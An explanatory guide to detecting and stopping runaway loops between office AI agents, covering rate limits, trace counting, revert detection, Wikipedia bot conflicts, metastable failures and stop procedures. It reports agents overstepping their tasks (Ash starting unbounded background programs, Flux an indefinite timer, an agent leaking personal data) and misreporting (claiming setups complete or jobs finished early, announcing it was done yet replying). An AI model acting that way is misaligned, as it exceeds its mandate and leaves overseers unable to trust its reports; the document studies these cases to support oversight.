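The 97% applies to a full memory, and the researchers deliberately made the limited memories small, at 375 to 1,500 tokens, or roughly 280 to 1,100 words. Real agents have far more space, so the experiment is little help in estimating how soon an office agent would start forgetting rejections. In practice, token use may become a problem first. Keeping every reply took 10.5 times as many tokens as giving the model only the conversation it needed.

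Giving an agent more memory doesn't always help. In another test, an agent had up to 20 invitations to answer and had already promised some of its hours. Even with all its earlier replies available, it offered an hour it had already promised in 60% to 69% of cases. A short list of promised hours reduced this to 28% at 20 invitations. The list is easy to keep, and ordinary software can check it before the agent replies.

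Sreedhar and colleagues also tested deposits, which move a message ahead of others in the inbox. The sender gets the deposit back if the recipient reads and answers the message, and otherwise loses it. In societies of 1,000 to 16,000 agents, one agent had to find ten of the 24 others that shared an interest. Under heavy spam, recipients that read messages in order of arrival never saw a request. When they read messages with deposits first, the search found about 60% of the matching agents.

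The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers deliberately set the amount of spam so high that reading in order of arrival would fail, and in the main runs only genuine senders paid deposits. When spammers could pay the same deposit, the advantage disappeared. When spammers paid double, recipients read no genuine requests. The size of the societies also adds less evidence than it seems to, because agents with identical information shared one answer, so a run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 model calls.

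Inside a company, nearly every message is genuine, so if deposits were plentiful, every agent would attach one and the order of messages would hardly change. Deposits might work if each owner had only a few at a time, perhaps three. Owners would soon get their deposits back if their questions deserved answers, but would run out if they kept sending pointless reminders. An owner could also run out just before something urgent came up, so people need another way to reach each other, such as the phone.

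Deposits are only one way for an agent to choose which messages to read. In another test, an agent received 32 messages but could read only some of them. Only one message mattered, and eight of the irrelevant ones also carried deposits.

| How the agent chose | Found it with 4 reads | Tokens | Found it with 16 reads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 500 | 53% | 753 |
| Deposits first | 39% | 434 | 100% | 371 |
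| Model chose from one-line summaries | 77% | 1,177 | 96% | 1,341 |

Reading all 32 messages took 740 tokens, fewer than having the model choose which ones to read. So when messages are short, an elaborate way of choosing can use more tokens than it saves. Having a model choose makes more sense when messages are long or come with attachments.

An inbox can also block requests that people need answered. When the model sorted messages into folders, it often classified genuine requests as junk. The losses grow if a request has to pass through several agents. In a simulation of heavy spam on the contact network of a real organization with 1,005 members, half the agents read messages with deposits first and the rest read messages in order of arrival. Compared with when every agent used deposits, searches that contacted agents directly found 42% as many matches, and searches that relied on agents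 to forward the request found 5% as many. A successful forwarded request passed through almost four inboxes on average. If each agent had a 50% chance of reading it, about 6% of requests would get through four inboxes, which is close to the 5% in the simulation.

A sender who doesn't know whether anybody has read a message may send another. The inbox should therefore let senders check whether a message is waiting, read or answered, without sending them a notice that could wake their agents.

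### Setting the numbers in the office of three

Ana, Ben and Chloe's joint tests allowed 12 messages and changes for one job, which gives them a starting point for their limits.

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 12 messages and changes a day | The agents leave the ticket alone, and each owner gets one notice |
| One agent | A burst of 5, then 20 an hour | The harness holds the rest, and the agent checks that each is still needed |
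| Reading | 10 messages every 15 minutes, taking turns between senders | The rest wait in the inbox |
| Unanswered requests | One reminder after half an hour | After an hour, the agent tells its owner |
| Spending | A daily budget, with a third held back for the owner | The agent works only on its owner's requests |

The limit on a ticket does the most to stop the loop of bookings and date changes on the trigger map, if the harness also counts bookings made because of the ticket. Each round involves four changes, so the agents would have to stop after three rounds. The limit on each agent would be far too loose by itself. Chloe's agent makes two of the four changes, so a limit of 20 an hour would let the loop run ten times an hour, all day. A loop that ran only once a day would stay below every limit in the table.

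The office will probably set some of these limits wrong, so it should try them out before enforcing them. Microsoft did something similar when it began to enforce its receiving limit in 2021. It gave administrators a program that listed the mailboxes already receiving more than 3,600 messages an hour. It also started with a higher limit and lowered it in steps, and mailboxes with critical work could get a temporary exception. For the first two weeks, the office's harnesses could only record what they would have blocked. If those records include messages that Ana needed to send, the office can raise that limit or exempt that kind of message before anyone loses work.

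## Detecting loops and conflicts while agents run

A limit on messages per hour stops fast loops but lets slow ones through. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's every message with their thoughts and a follow-up question, though the researcher owned neither agent. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

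That is roughly 280 tokens an hour. If a message took 100 tokens on average, the two agents together sent fewer than three messages an hour. The limits for Ana, Ben and Chloe's office allow each agent 20. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* describes a guard that counts the messages between two bots in both directions and silences the pair for a while if they send too many within a set time. OpenClaw warns that slower exchanges can continue.

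The 60,000 tokens amount to about 45,000 words, which is not a large expense. The agents also did work that nobody had asked for. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a timer to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

The researcher had ordered the agents to keep answering, so the case is weak evidence of how often such loops start by accident. Three earlier attempts had failed to produce an endless conversation, but in one of them the researcher asked Ash to watch a file and write the time of each check into the same file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Anyone counting only messages would have missed both programs.

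The experiment grew out of a false alarm. The agents' owner had seen them answering each other, panicked, and took down one of them, Flux. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making the agents write more. Two agents taking turns can look the same whether or not a person is prompting them, so a detector needs to track more than the number of messages.

### Following everything that one event causes

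A harness can give the first event in a chain a trace number and copy that number onto every message, calendar change and ticket edit that follows from it. It can also count how often each agent has run under that number. A high count means that an agent's actions keep triggering it again. A long chain in which twenty agents each run once keeps every agent's count at one.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses this method in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's program whenever a certain event occurs. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, describes a program that takes an order from a queue and should put the processed order into a second queue. Because of a wrong setting, it puts the order back into the first queue, which makes the program run again.

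Each event carries a line of data with a code for the program and a count, such as "43e12f0f:5". The 5 is the number of times the program has run because of the same original event. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the customer. The check is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions in August.

Lambda can miss a loop if any step fails to pass on the count. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, this happens when a loop runs through an unsupported service, such as the database DynamoDB, or when a program uses an old version of AWS's tools. A calendar that drops the trace number would cause the same problem in an office. Flux's timer would too, because the count would restart each time the timer woke Flux. To prevent this, the harness would have to give the new run the trace number of whatever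 message that run found.

Lambda's check can also stop harmless work. When a program handles several messages in one run, Lambda uses the highest count among them, and if that exceeds 16, it drops the whole batch. The same problem can occur when an agent wakes at a heartbeat and reads ten messages, so its harness should hold back only the message with the high count.

Some customers build loops on purpose and turn off the loop check for those programs, but this also removes the measurement that would warn them of a runaway loop. If an agent has a legitimate repeating job, raising its threshold is safer than exempting it from the check.

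Like a hop limit, a count of 16 still allows a huge number of runs if each run sends several messages, so an office should also count all the runs under one trace number.

### Counting steps since a person last acted

The second signal would have prevented the false alarm about Flux. The harness counts the automatic messages and changes in an exchange and resets the count to zero whenever a person does something. The count stays low when a user steps in every few messages, but it would have kept rising during the nine-day loop.

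papercup's *Multi-bot orchestration* describes a simple version for bots on the chat service Discord. Each papercup bot counts its own replies in a channel since the last human message. After three, it ignores other bots until a person writes something.

In a busy office channel, this count would reset too easily. If someone asked about lunch, each agent could send three more replies about the report. The harness should keep a separate count for each ticket or trace number and reset it only when a person acts on that matter. Even then, the harness would treat a person who pastes an agent's text without reading it the same as one who has thought about it.

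### Repeated actions and similar texts

To find exact repetition, a program can use a hash, a short code computed from a piece of text or data. Identical inputs always give the same hash, and different ones almost never do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as two actions, number i and a later number j, for which

hash(action i) = hash(action j) and j − i ≤ W

where an action is a tool together with the exact request to it, and W is how many steps back the program looks.

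*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes adding a check of this kind after agents kept repeating the same request, such as trying to read a file that did not exist. Limits on the number of steps had been too coarse to catch this. The new check catches loops within three repetitions, then asks the user whether to allow the action or stop. OpenClaw has a similar check, off by default, that warns after 10 repetitions and blocks after 20. It also looks for two actions that alternate and for repeated checks of something that hasn't changed.

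Agents that thank each other rarely use exactly the same words twice, so exact hashes miss the repetition. A simple measure of near-duplicates is the number of different words two messages share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. "Thank you for the quick update on the report" and the same sentence with "helpful" instead of "quick" share 7 of 9 words, or 78%. But "The figures will come on Wednesday" and "The figures will come on Thursday" share 5 of 7, or 71%, so an alarm set at 70% would treat an important change of date as a repetition.

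More advanced measures have similar trouble. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,575 runs of agents they had built to answer questions about the stock market. In 57 runs, the agents repeated steps without learning anything new. The researchers call this a bad cycle, and they compared several ways of finding such runs automatically.

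| What the detector compared | Bad cycles it found | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the agents' steps | 88% | 30% |
| The similarity of their outputs | 91% | 16% |
| The order first, then the similarity | 86% | 62% |

Checking for similarity alone raised 267 false alarms, mainly because the program rated tables of two companies' daily share prices as similar even when the prices were very different.

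The results in the table are probably better than the methods would achieve on new runs, because the researchers reported the thresholds that worked best on these same runs. Bad cycles were also fairly common, at 3.6% of runs. If only one exchange in 1,000 were a bad cycle, the combined method, with the same error rates, would raise about 23 false alarms for every cycle it found. An office that expects few loops therefore needs a stricter rule for raising alarms, or people will learn to ignore them.

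### Measuring progress from the work itself

Repetition matters less if the work is moving forward, but agents' own reports of progress are unreliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested models on simulated customer-service jobs for a telecom company. The models had to end each reply with a tag that said how far the job had got, and the study compared these tags with the actual state of the simulated system.

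When a job was partly done, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag only 6% to 12% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right every time at that stage after the researchers removed extra formatting around its replies, but it tagged finished jobs correctly only 48% of the time. Some of those errors may come from the wording of the tag. Some jobs ended with a transfer to a human, and a model could reasonably treat the customer's problem as unsolved.

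In an office, an agent that doesn't recognize that a job is finished may keep chasing colleagues, and one that declares a job finished too early can hide a livelock. In one run, a model declared a job complete even though the customer's connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second and the job required at least 200.

The harness should therefore check whether the work is progressing. For the quarterly report, three facts are enough: whether the ticket has the sales figures attached, whether Ben has marked the report finished, and whether the client has received it. To detect a problem, the harness should count the messages and changes since any of these facts last changed. It should ignore the due date, because agents can move it repeatedly without getting any closer to a finished report.

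Counting steps works better here than counting hours. If Chloe is busy with the audit until Thursday, two quiet days without progress are normal, but thirty messages without progress are not.

### Shared objects that return to an earlier state

The harness can detect a revert war by hashing the object after every change and comparing the result with earlier hashes. If the due date goes from Wednesday to Thursday and back, the third hash matches the first. The hash should cover only the fields that matter, because if it included the time of a ticket's last edit, it would never match an earlier one.

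This signal misses changes that keep going in one direction, such as the prices of the book about flies. It can also give false alarms, as researchers found when they used it to look for fights between Wikipedia's bots.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, studied roughly the first ten years of edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia. They defined a revert as undoing an edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. To find reverts, they hashed the complete article after each edit. If the hash of version 5 matched that of version 3, whoever made version 5 had reverted whoever made version 4.

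On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over ten years, compared with 3 times for humans. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German, but the difference between those two disappeared when the researchers accounted for how much the bots edited. They concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement".

A figure of 105 reverts over ten years is less than one a month, which is low for programs that edit far more than people do. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that most of the disagreement came from bots maintaining links between language editions, and that it probably ended in 2013, when Wikipedia changed how it stored those links.

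### How upkeep came to look like fighting

The largest apparent bot fight on record came from a change in how Wikipedia stored links between languages. Each article had carried a hidden list of links to its counterparts in other languages, which bots had kept up to date for years. A new central database, Wikidata, made the lists redundant, and a bot named Addbot had the job of removing them. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013.

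Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission in February, and reviewers approved the job within two days. He also got approval from other language editions and kept a public page showing where and when the bot would run. Addbot's edits came too late to be included in the figure of 105 reverts per bot, but the same definition would have counted them as reverts.

Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. To separate conflict from upkeep, they used four kinds of evidence:

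1. **The time before the revert.** A bot that undoes a change within minutes is more likely to be in a fight than one that does so years later. In articles, the median was 62 days.
2. **Whether the other bot responded.** About 94% of reverts in articles drew no revert in return from the same bot on the same page.
3. **What the bots were doing.** The researchers read the edit histories and discussions behind selected cases, and sometimes asked other Wikipedia volunteers to check their interpretation.
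4. **The bots' own descriptions.** Bots leave a short summary with each edit. The researchers found more than 60 patterns in these summaries, used them to sort the reverts by type, and checked random samples of each type.

One case Geiger and Halfaker read involved a page that forwards readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. An editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, so a bot named Xqbot updated the forwarding page. About seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the page again, restoring its exact earlier text. Both bots ran the same code for the same purpose. Geiger and Halfaker found that maintaining forwarding pages and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

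Even repeated reverts on one page can be routine. One bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page against editing, and another removes it when the lock expires, often after 7 or 30 days. If administrators lock the page often, this can look like a long revert war. An office would see the same pattern if one agent marked a ticket "waiting for figures" every month and another removed the mark when the figures arrived.

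Geiger and Halfaker's most cautious estimate was that no more than 4% of the bot reverts in articles were conflicts. Their best estimate, about 0.5%, counted only reverts within 180 days where the same two bots had reverted each other's work on the same page more than once and the work was not of a routine type.

The estimate relies heavily on the edit summaries, which a bot's owner writes in advance and can get wrong. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references while its summaries still described the edits as rescues. AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage. The two bots reverted each other 41 times on one page in four days, and 396 times in all. Geiger and Halfaker knew about this case and counted it as a fight, but a similar bug that nobody had noticed could have been counted as upkeep.

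Both researchers had also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. This helped them understand the records, though it may have inclined them to interpret the records favorably. They published their code and samples, so others can check their work.

The first study was partly right. Well-meant bots do sometimes undo each other's edits, and this can go on for years. Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them each time it ran, which was every month or two. They went back and forth 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, although their owners had no real disagreement.

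The average of 105 reverts does not measure how often bots fight. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that bots tended to revert each other in return, but they counted each pair's reverts across all articles, so two bots tidying different pages could seem to be retaliating.

The 0.5% figure also does not directly correct the first study, because it covers fewer languages and later years. Those years include the mass removal of links in 2013, which added many routine reverts to the total.

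### What approval adds

On English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group must approve a bot for a specific task before the bot may edit articles. The bot normally works from its own account and must leave informative summaries of its edits. Its owner must respond to complaints or risk losing the approval, and any administrator can temporarily block a malfunctioning bot.

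Approved bots can still conflict, but the records make it easier to find out why and whom to ask. In 2009, editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new name but forgot to change a setting that RussBot followed, so RussBot moved them back. RussBot's owner, who was watching closely, corrected the setting and wrote to Cydebot's owner. Neither program had to be changed, because the fault was in the instructions people had given them.

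Approval takes longer to help when people disagree. Mathbot also maintained a list containing a type of link that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged, and other bots kept changing those links. Mathbot's owner found the list useful as it was. The editors took two months and 17,500 words to agree on keeping two separate lists.

Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is good evidence that the system can resolve conflicts, but weaker evidence that it finds them quickly. Nobody raised the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot for more than two years, though the owner fixed it once somebody did.

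Reverts can also reveal a faulty bot when no bots are in conflict. Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* examined four bots' edits from three weeks in January 2019 and found no conflicts between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves while updating lists. But humans had reverted RonBot hundreds of times, and in a sample of 20 of those reverted edits, 90% appeared to come from a malfunction. The bot was labeling footballers' articles as lacking a playing position when most of them had one. Users reported the fault, and the owner began repairs within two or three days. The samples were small, but they suggest that an office should check who made a revert before deciding what it means.

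For personal agents, the equivalent of approval would be a short register of each agent's owner, its regular jobs and the objects it may change. Each change should be labelled with the agent's name and the reason for the change. Owners should announce large clean-ups in advance, as Shoreland did, so that thousands of expected reversals don't cause the harness to raise an alarm.

### Who can see the whole loop

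Each owner can usually see only what their own agent sent and received. A chat company can see the messages in its service but not the calendar changes they led to. A vendor can see its own agents but not a competitor's. A code scanner such as IAL-Scan can find possible loops before agents run, but only within one project at a time.

In an office, the employer would therefore normally have to combine the records. Each harness could write to a common log, recording the trace number, the agent, the time, the object, a hash of the object's important fields, and whether a person had acted. Agents on private accounts would leave gaps in the log, but calendars and tickets usually keep their own edit histories, so the employer could still notice a due date going back and forth.

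This log contains no message text, but George and colleagues' results suggest that an office can start without reading messages if it is willing to check more false alarms. Their detector that used only the order of steps found 88% of the bad cycles. The one that also compared the content found 86%, but it raised about three-quarters fewer false alarms.

Even such a log reveals a lot about people. Readers can see when Chloe's agent is active, whom it contacts, and that Ben's agent has written to HR eleven times this week. Hashes also don't always hide the original values. A due date has only a few hundred likely values, so anyone could compute the hash of each and look for a match. Computing the hashes with a secret key prevents this, as long as the people reading the log don't have the key.

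Storing the full text is riskier. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number from an email, but revealed it, along with bank and medical details, when the stranger asked for the whole email. A log that copied all of an agent's messages would duplicate such details, perhaps where more people could read them. Each owner could instead keep the text outside the common log and open the relevant messages only after an alarm.

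Deleting the log early protects privacy but hides slow conflicts. With records going back only 30 days, many of FrescoBot's changes would have looked like isolated edits. An office could keep the hashes of due dates and bookings for a year and delete the records of who wrote to whom after a month. Laws on monitoring staff vary by country, so the employer should check them first and tell everyone what the log contains.

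### An alarm for the office of three

Ana, Ben and Chloe could use one rule for every ticket, and for any trace number that has no ticket. The harness alerts all three of them if, since a person last acted on the matter, either of these has happened:

- The agents have made nine messages and changes without any of the three facts about the report changing.
- The due date or a booking has returned to an earlier value twice.

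The alarm threshold of nine comes from the office's own rules. The orderly version of Tuesday took six messages and changes, and the scheduling contract allows up to eight messages, so an orderly day or a scheduling exchange can finish without setting off the alarm. Nine is also below the ticket's daily limit of 12, which gives people a chance to step in before the agents have to stop.

Suppose somebody restores the agents' old permissions by mistake, and the loop of bookings and date changes starts again. A booking that goes back to "none" already counts as having returned.

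| Change | Booking | Due date | Returns so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | None | Wednesday | None |
| 1. Ben's agent books Chloe | Wednesday, 10:00 | Wednesday | None |
| 2. Chloe's agent deletes the booking | None | Wednesday | Booking once |
| 3. Chloe's agent moves the due date | None | Thursday | Booking once |
| 4. Ana's agent moves it back | None | Wednesday | Booking once, date once |
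| 5. Ben's agent books Chloe again | Wednesday, 10:00 | Wednesday | Booking twice, date once |

The alarm goes off at the fifth change. If Ben's agent picks a different time, the alarm goes off at the sixth, when Chloe's agent deletes that booking too.

Ash and Flux would have set off the first condition. At 100 tokens a message, they would have reached nine messages in about three hours, if the trace number survived Flux's timer. The same condition would catch agents that each add 10% to an estimate, even though the estimate never returns to an earlier value. By the ninth step, an estimate of two days would have grown to 4.7 days.

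Some alarms will be false. A client's invitation might conflict with Chloe's half-hour with Ben, so her agent cancels the booking. If the client then withdraws the invitation, the agents might book the same time again, which makes two returns even though nothing is wrong. A busy ticket could also need both a round of questions and a long search for a meeting time, which together can take 14 steps.

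The rule will miss some trouble as well:

- On the original Tuesday, the agents had made seven messages and changes when Ben copied two sentences from his agent's summary into an email. That counted as a human act and reset the count, although Ben had decided nothing.
- If Chloe's agent attaches an empty file as the sales figures, the harness records progress.
- If the client's agent answers Ana's, the trace number may be lost in the outside email, and each reply then starts a new count.
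- A revert war that takes a month per round can go on unnoticed if somebody edits the ticket every week. Searching the edit histories once a month, without resetting for human acts, would find it.

The office can run the rule silently for two weeks alongside its trial of the limits. Suppose it flags 6 of 100 tickets, and the owners judge that the agents were stuck on 2 of those. The other 4 are false alarms, a manageable number for three people over two weeks. The owners should also check for misses by reading the histories of some unflagged tickets. If they read 20 at random and find nothing wrong, the rule could still be missing trouble in up to about 14% of unflagged tickets, because even at that rate, about one in twenty random samples of that size would contain no troubled tickets.

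The alert has to go to the owners as a notice that no agent may answer. Otherwise, Ana's agent might start sending the other agents follow-ups about it. The alert should show the last few steps, the values that keep changing, and what a person last did and when. Before deciding to shut an agent down, Flux's owner could have seen from that last detail that a user was prompting the agents.

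## Stopping a runaway exchange and starting again

When an alarm shows that agents are stuck, the quickest response is to shut them all down. This ends the exchange, but it also ends everything else the agents were doing for their owners. Any wrong dates and unread messages will still be there when the agents restart. Stopping only the runaway exchange takes a few minutes longer but leaves less to repair.

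### The order of the steps

1. **Cut the connection that carries the loop.** The trigger map shows where it runs. Removing one permission, or stopping one calendar from triggering one agent, leaves the agents free to do their other work. If the loop has a second path, it will continue there until somebody cuts that too. If nobody can find the path quickly, or the agents are writing to people outside the company, block all the agents involved from sending or changing anything.
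2. **Hold the waiting messages.** The harness should move them to a place where no agent reads them, then expire duplicates and questions that somebody has already answered. If the office skips this step, the old messages will trigger the agents again when the connection returns.
3. **Undo the changes to shared objects.** Restore the last version that a person chose, which may be older than the one just before the alarm, and keep any edits people have made since. Switch off the objects' triggers first, or the agents will respond to the repair as if it were a new change. If nobody undoes the changes, colleagues may plan around a wrong date.
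4. **Tell the owners.** They need to know what has stopped, what has changed back and what they have to decide. An owner who notices only that an agent has gone quiet may switch it on again.
5. **Fix the cause, then repeat the joint test.** The price of the book about flies was climbing again within days of its reset.
6. **Restart the agents at staggered times.** If ten agents return ten minutes apart, this takes 90 minutes. If messages start to multiply after the fourth returns, the office knows where to look. If all ten return together, they may all find the same overdue work at once, and nobody can tell which one restarted the trouble.

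A stop can be narrow only if somebody has built narrow controls beforehand. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case where those controls were missing. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited.

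Stopping the exchange also requires stopping whatever the agents have started elsewhere. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates to other agents, so that overseers can interrupt them. For example, cutting Ash off from its chat channel would not have ended the two background programs it had started.

### Stopping the loop in the office of three

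Suppose the mistakenly restored permissions have just set off the alarm, when Ben's agent booked Chloe for the second time.

Ana stops Ben's agent from accessing Chloe's calendar. This breaks the path through all three agents, but Ana's agent and Chloe's could still move the due date back and forth, so Ana also stops Chloe's agent from changing the date. The harness holds back the trigger from the latest booking, because it would make Chloe's agent delete that booking and continue the exchange.

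With the triggers off, Ana deletes the booking herself. The due date is already back to Wednesday, the date she agreed with the client, so she leaves it alone. She then tells Ben and Chloe what happened. The client still expects the report on Wednesday and Chloe still has no time before Thursday, so the three of them have to resolve that conflict themselves.

In this case, removing the permissions also fixes most of the problem, because neither agent should have had them. Somebody still has to find out how the agents got them back. If the settings now match the ones that passed the joint tests, the office doesn't need to test them again. It can switch the triggers back on for Chloe's agent first, then Ben's, and Ana's last, because the heartbeat on Ana's agent makes it look for overdue work.

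### Why the trouble can outlast its cause

A runaway exchange sometimes continues after its original cause is removed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this pattern. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed.

Imagine a manager's agent that can read 100 messages an hour. Colleagues' agents send it 60 new requests an hour, so it normally keeps up easily. But for every message still unread on the hour, the sender's agent sends another, and nothing merges the duplicates. If u messages are unread at the start of an hour, then u reminders and 60 new requests arrive, and the agent reads 100. The number left is

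u + u + 60 − 100 = 2u − 40

A backlog below 40 therefore shrinks, and one above 40 grows. Suppose the agent goes offline and is fully working again at ten o'clock.

| Time | Unread after half an hour offline | Unread after an hour offline |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 30 | 60 |
| 11:00 | 20 | 80 |
| 12:00 | 0 | 120 |
| 13:00 | 0 | 200 |
| 14:00 | 0 | 360 |

After the longer outage, the agent works at full speed for four hours and ends up with six times the backlog. If it reads messages in order of arrival, 80 of the 100 it reads in the last hour are reminders. Of the 360 still unread at two o'clock, 240 are reminders.

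Even if everybody stopped sending new requests at that point, the 360 unread messages would trigger 360 reminders, and an hour later there would be 620 unread messages. Turning off the reminders lets the backlog shrink, but only by 40 messages an hour, so clearing it takes nine hours. If the harness also discards the 240 reminders already in the backlog, 120 requests remain and the agent catches up in three hours.

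Servers have the same problem. In an invented example from Charapko (2024), a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 750. After a spike overloads it, its operators have to cut the load from this normal level to below about 500 before it recovers.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 such failures at 11 organizations, mostly from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55%, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by dropping requests, and some rebooted servers to empty the queues. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. The researchers searched for retries and load reduction as signs of a metastable failure, so those two shares may be too high. These were failures of large computer services, and nobody seems to have documented one among office agents, but the example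 above needs only a reader with limited capacity and senders that repeat themselves.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-documented brief halt to programs that were triggering each other happened on a futures exchange on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length.

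At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program's target was to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, and they soon began passing contracts among themselves. According to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This mattered because the fund's program tried each minute to sell 90 contracts for every 1,000 that had changed hands in the minute before, even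 if traders were passing the same ones back and forth. The price of the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the later journal version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, traders could still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. CME Group, the exchange's owner, told the SEC that the price restarted slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and reached 1,097 within three minutes. By 3:08, it was nearly back where it had been before the fall.

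The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, as FOW notes, so the market recovered while the selling that set off the fall was still going on. The reverse happened to the manager's agent, which stayed overloaded after its outage had ended. In both cases, the other programs' responses mattered at least as much as the original shock.

The pause covered only one market. CME Group testified that share prices were still falling steeply when the E-mini stopped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Similarly, agents may keep changing the calendar after an office pauses its chat channel.

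It is hard to know how much of the recovery came from the pause. There was only one pause, buyers might have returned anyway, and CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard. The contrast with the stock market, which was not paused, is some evidence that the pause helped. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening.

An office can copy much of this design. The pause started automatically, which matters when programs act faster than people can read. The exchange kept accepting orders without carrying them out, just as a harness can accept messages without waking an agent. The exchange also had a set procedure for reopening.

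A five-second pause can work in a market because a falling price gives people a reason to buy, and the pause can give buyers time to arrive and correct the price. Nothing comparable corrects a reply loop. Two agents that had been thanking each other would resume after five seconds, so a pause in an office has to last until a person has dealt with the cause. Even for markets, an advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

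### The agent that kept saying it was done

Workers can't rely on an agent to stop a runaway exchange. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week experiment that included Ash and Flux's nine-day exchange, Ash published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered, demanding more. Ash removed names from its memory files and finally agreed to leave the chat server.

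Ash then announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues note that it had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Each new message triggered another run, and each announcement was itself a reply, which could have triggered another message if the recipient had been an agent.

Alex was deliberately pressuring the agent, so the case doesn't show how often agents get into this state. The missing mute function is a more general problem because it doesn't depend on the model. A better model might produce no text, but the harness would still have to run it on every message. The mute function therefore belongs in the harness, which can drop a message before the model reads it.

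Ash's owner, Chris, changed the agent's behavior with a single message. Ash had spent over an hour promising to leave when Chris told it that the server belonged to it and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay." This shows that an agent can put its owner's word above other people's, but it is weak evidence that an owner can stop an agent by asking, because Chris was telling Ash to stay and Ash still had no way to be silent.

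### Who may stop another person's agent

Perez argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice rather than a button. Someone must have the authority to stop the system, know what evidence justifies stopping it, and be willing to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, got caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, although anyone present had the authority to.

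Colleagues may hesitate even longer over an agent that belongs to somebody else, especially somebody senior. The opposite mistake also happens. Flux's owner shut it down over a loop that turned out not to be one. An office can make both mistakes less likely by separating a pause, which loses nothing, from a shutdown:

- Any employee may pause the connection between two agents, or stop an agent from sending. They give a reason, and the harness tells the owner immediately.
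- The owner, or a named person who runs the system, decides when to lift the pause. It shouldn't lapse by itself, because the loop could resume with nobody watching.
- Only those two may shut down an agent completely.
- The harness may pause agents automatically, but no personal agent may pause another. Otherwise Ana's agent could end an argument about the due date by silencing Chloe's.

Somebody could misuse the first rule to silence an agent that keeps asking for overdue work. A public list of pauses and the reasons for them would make this easy to spot.

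The law gives offices little guidance on stopping a runaway exchange and starting again. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

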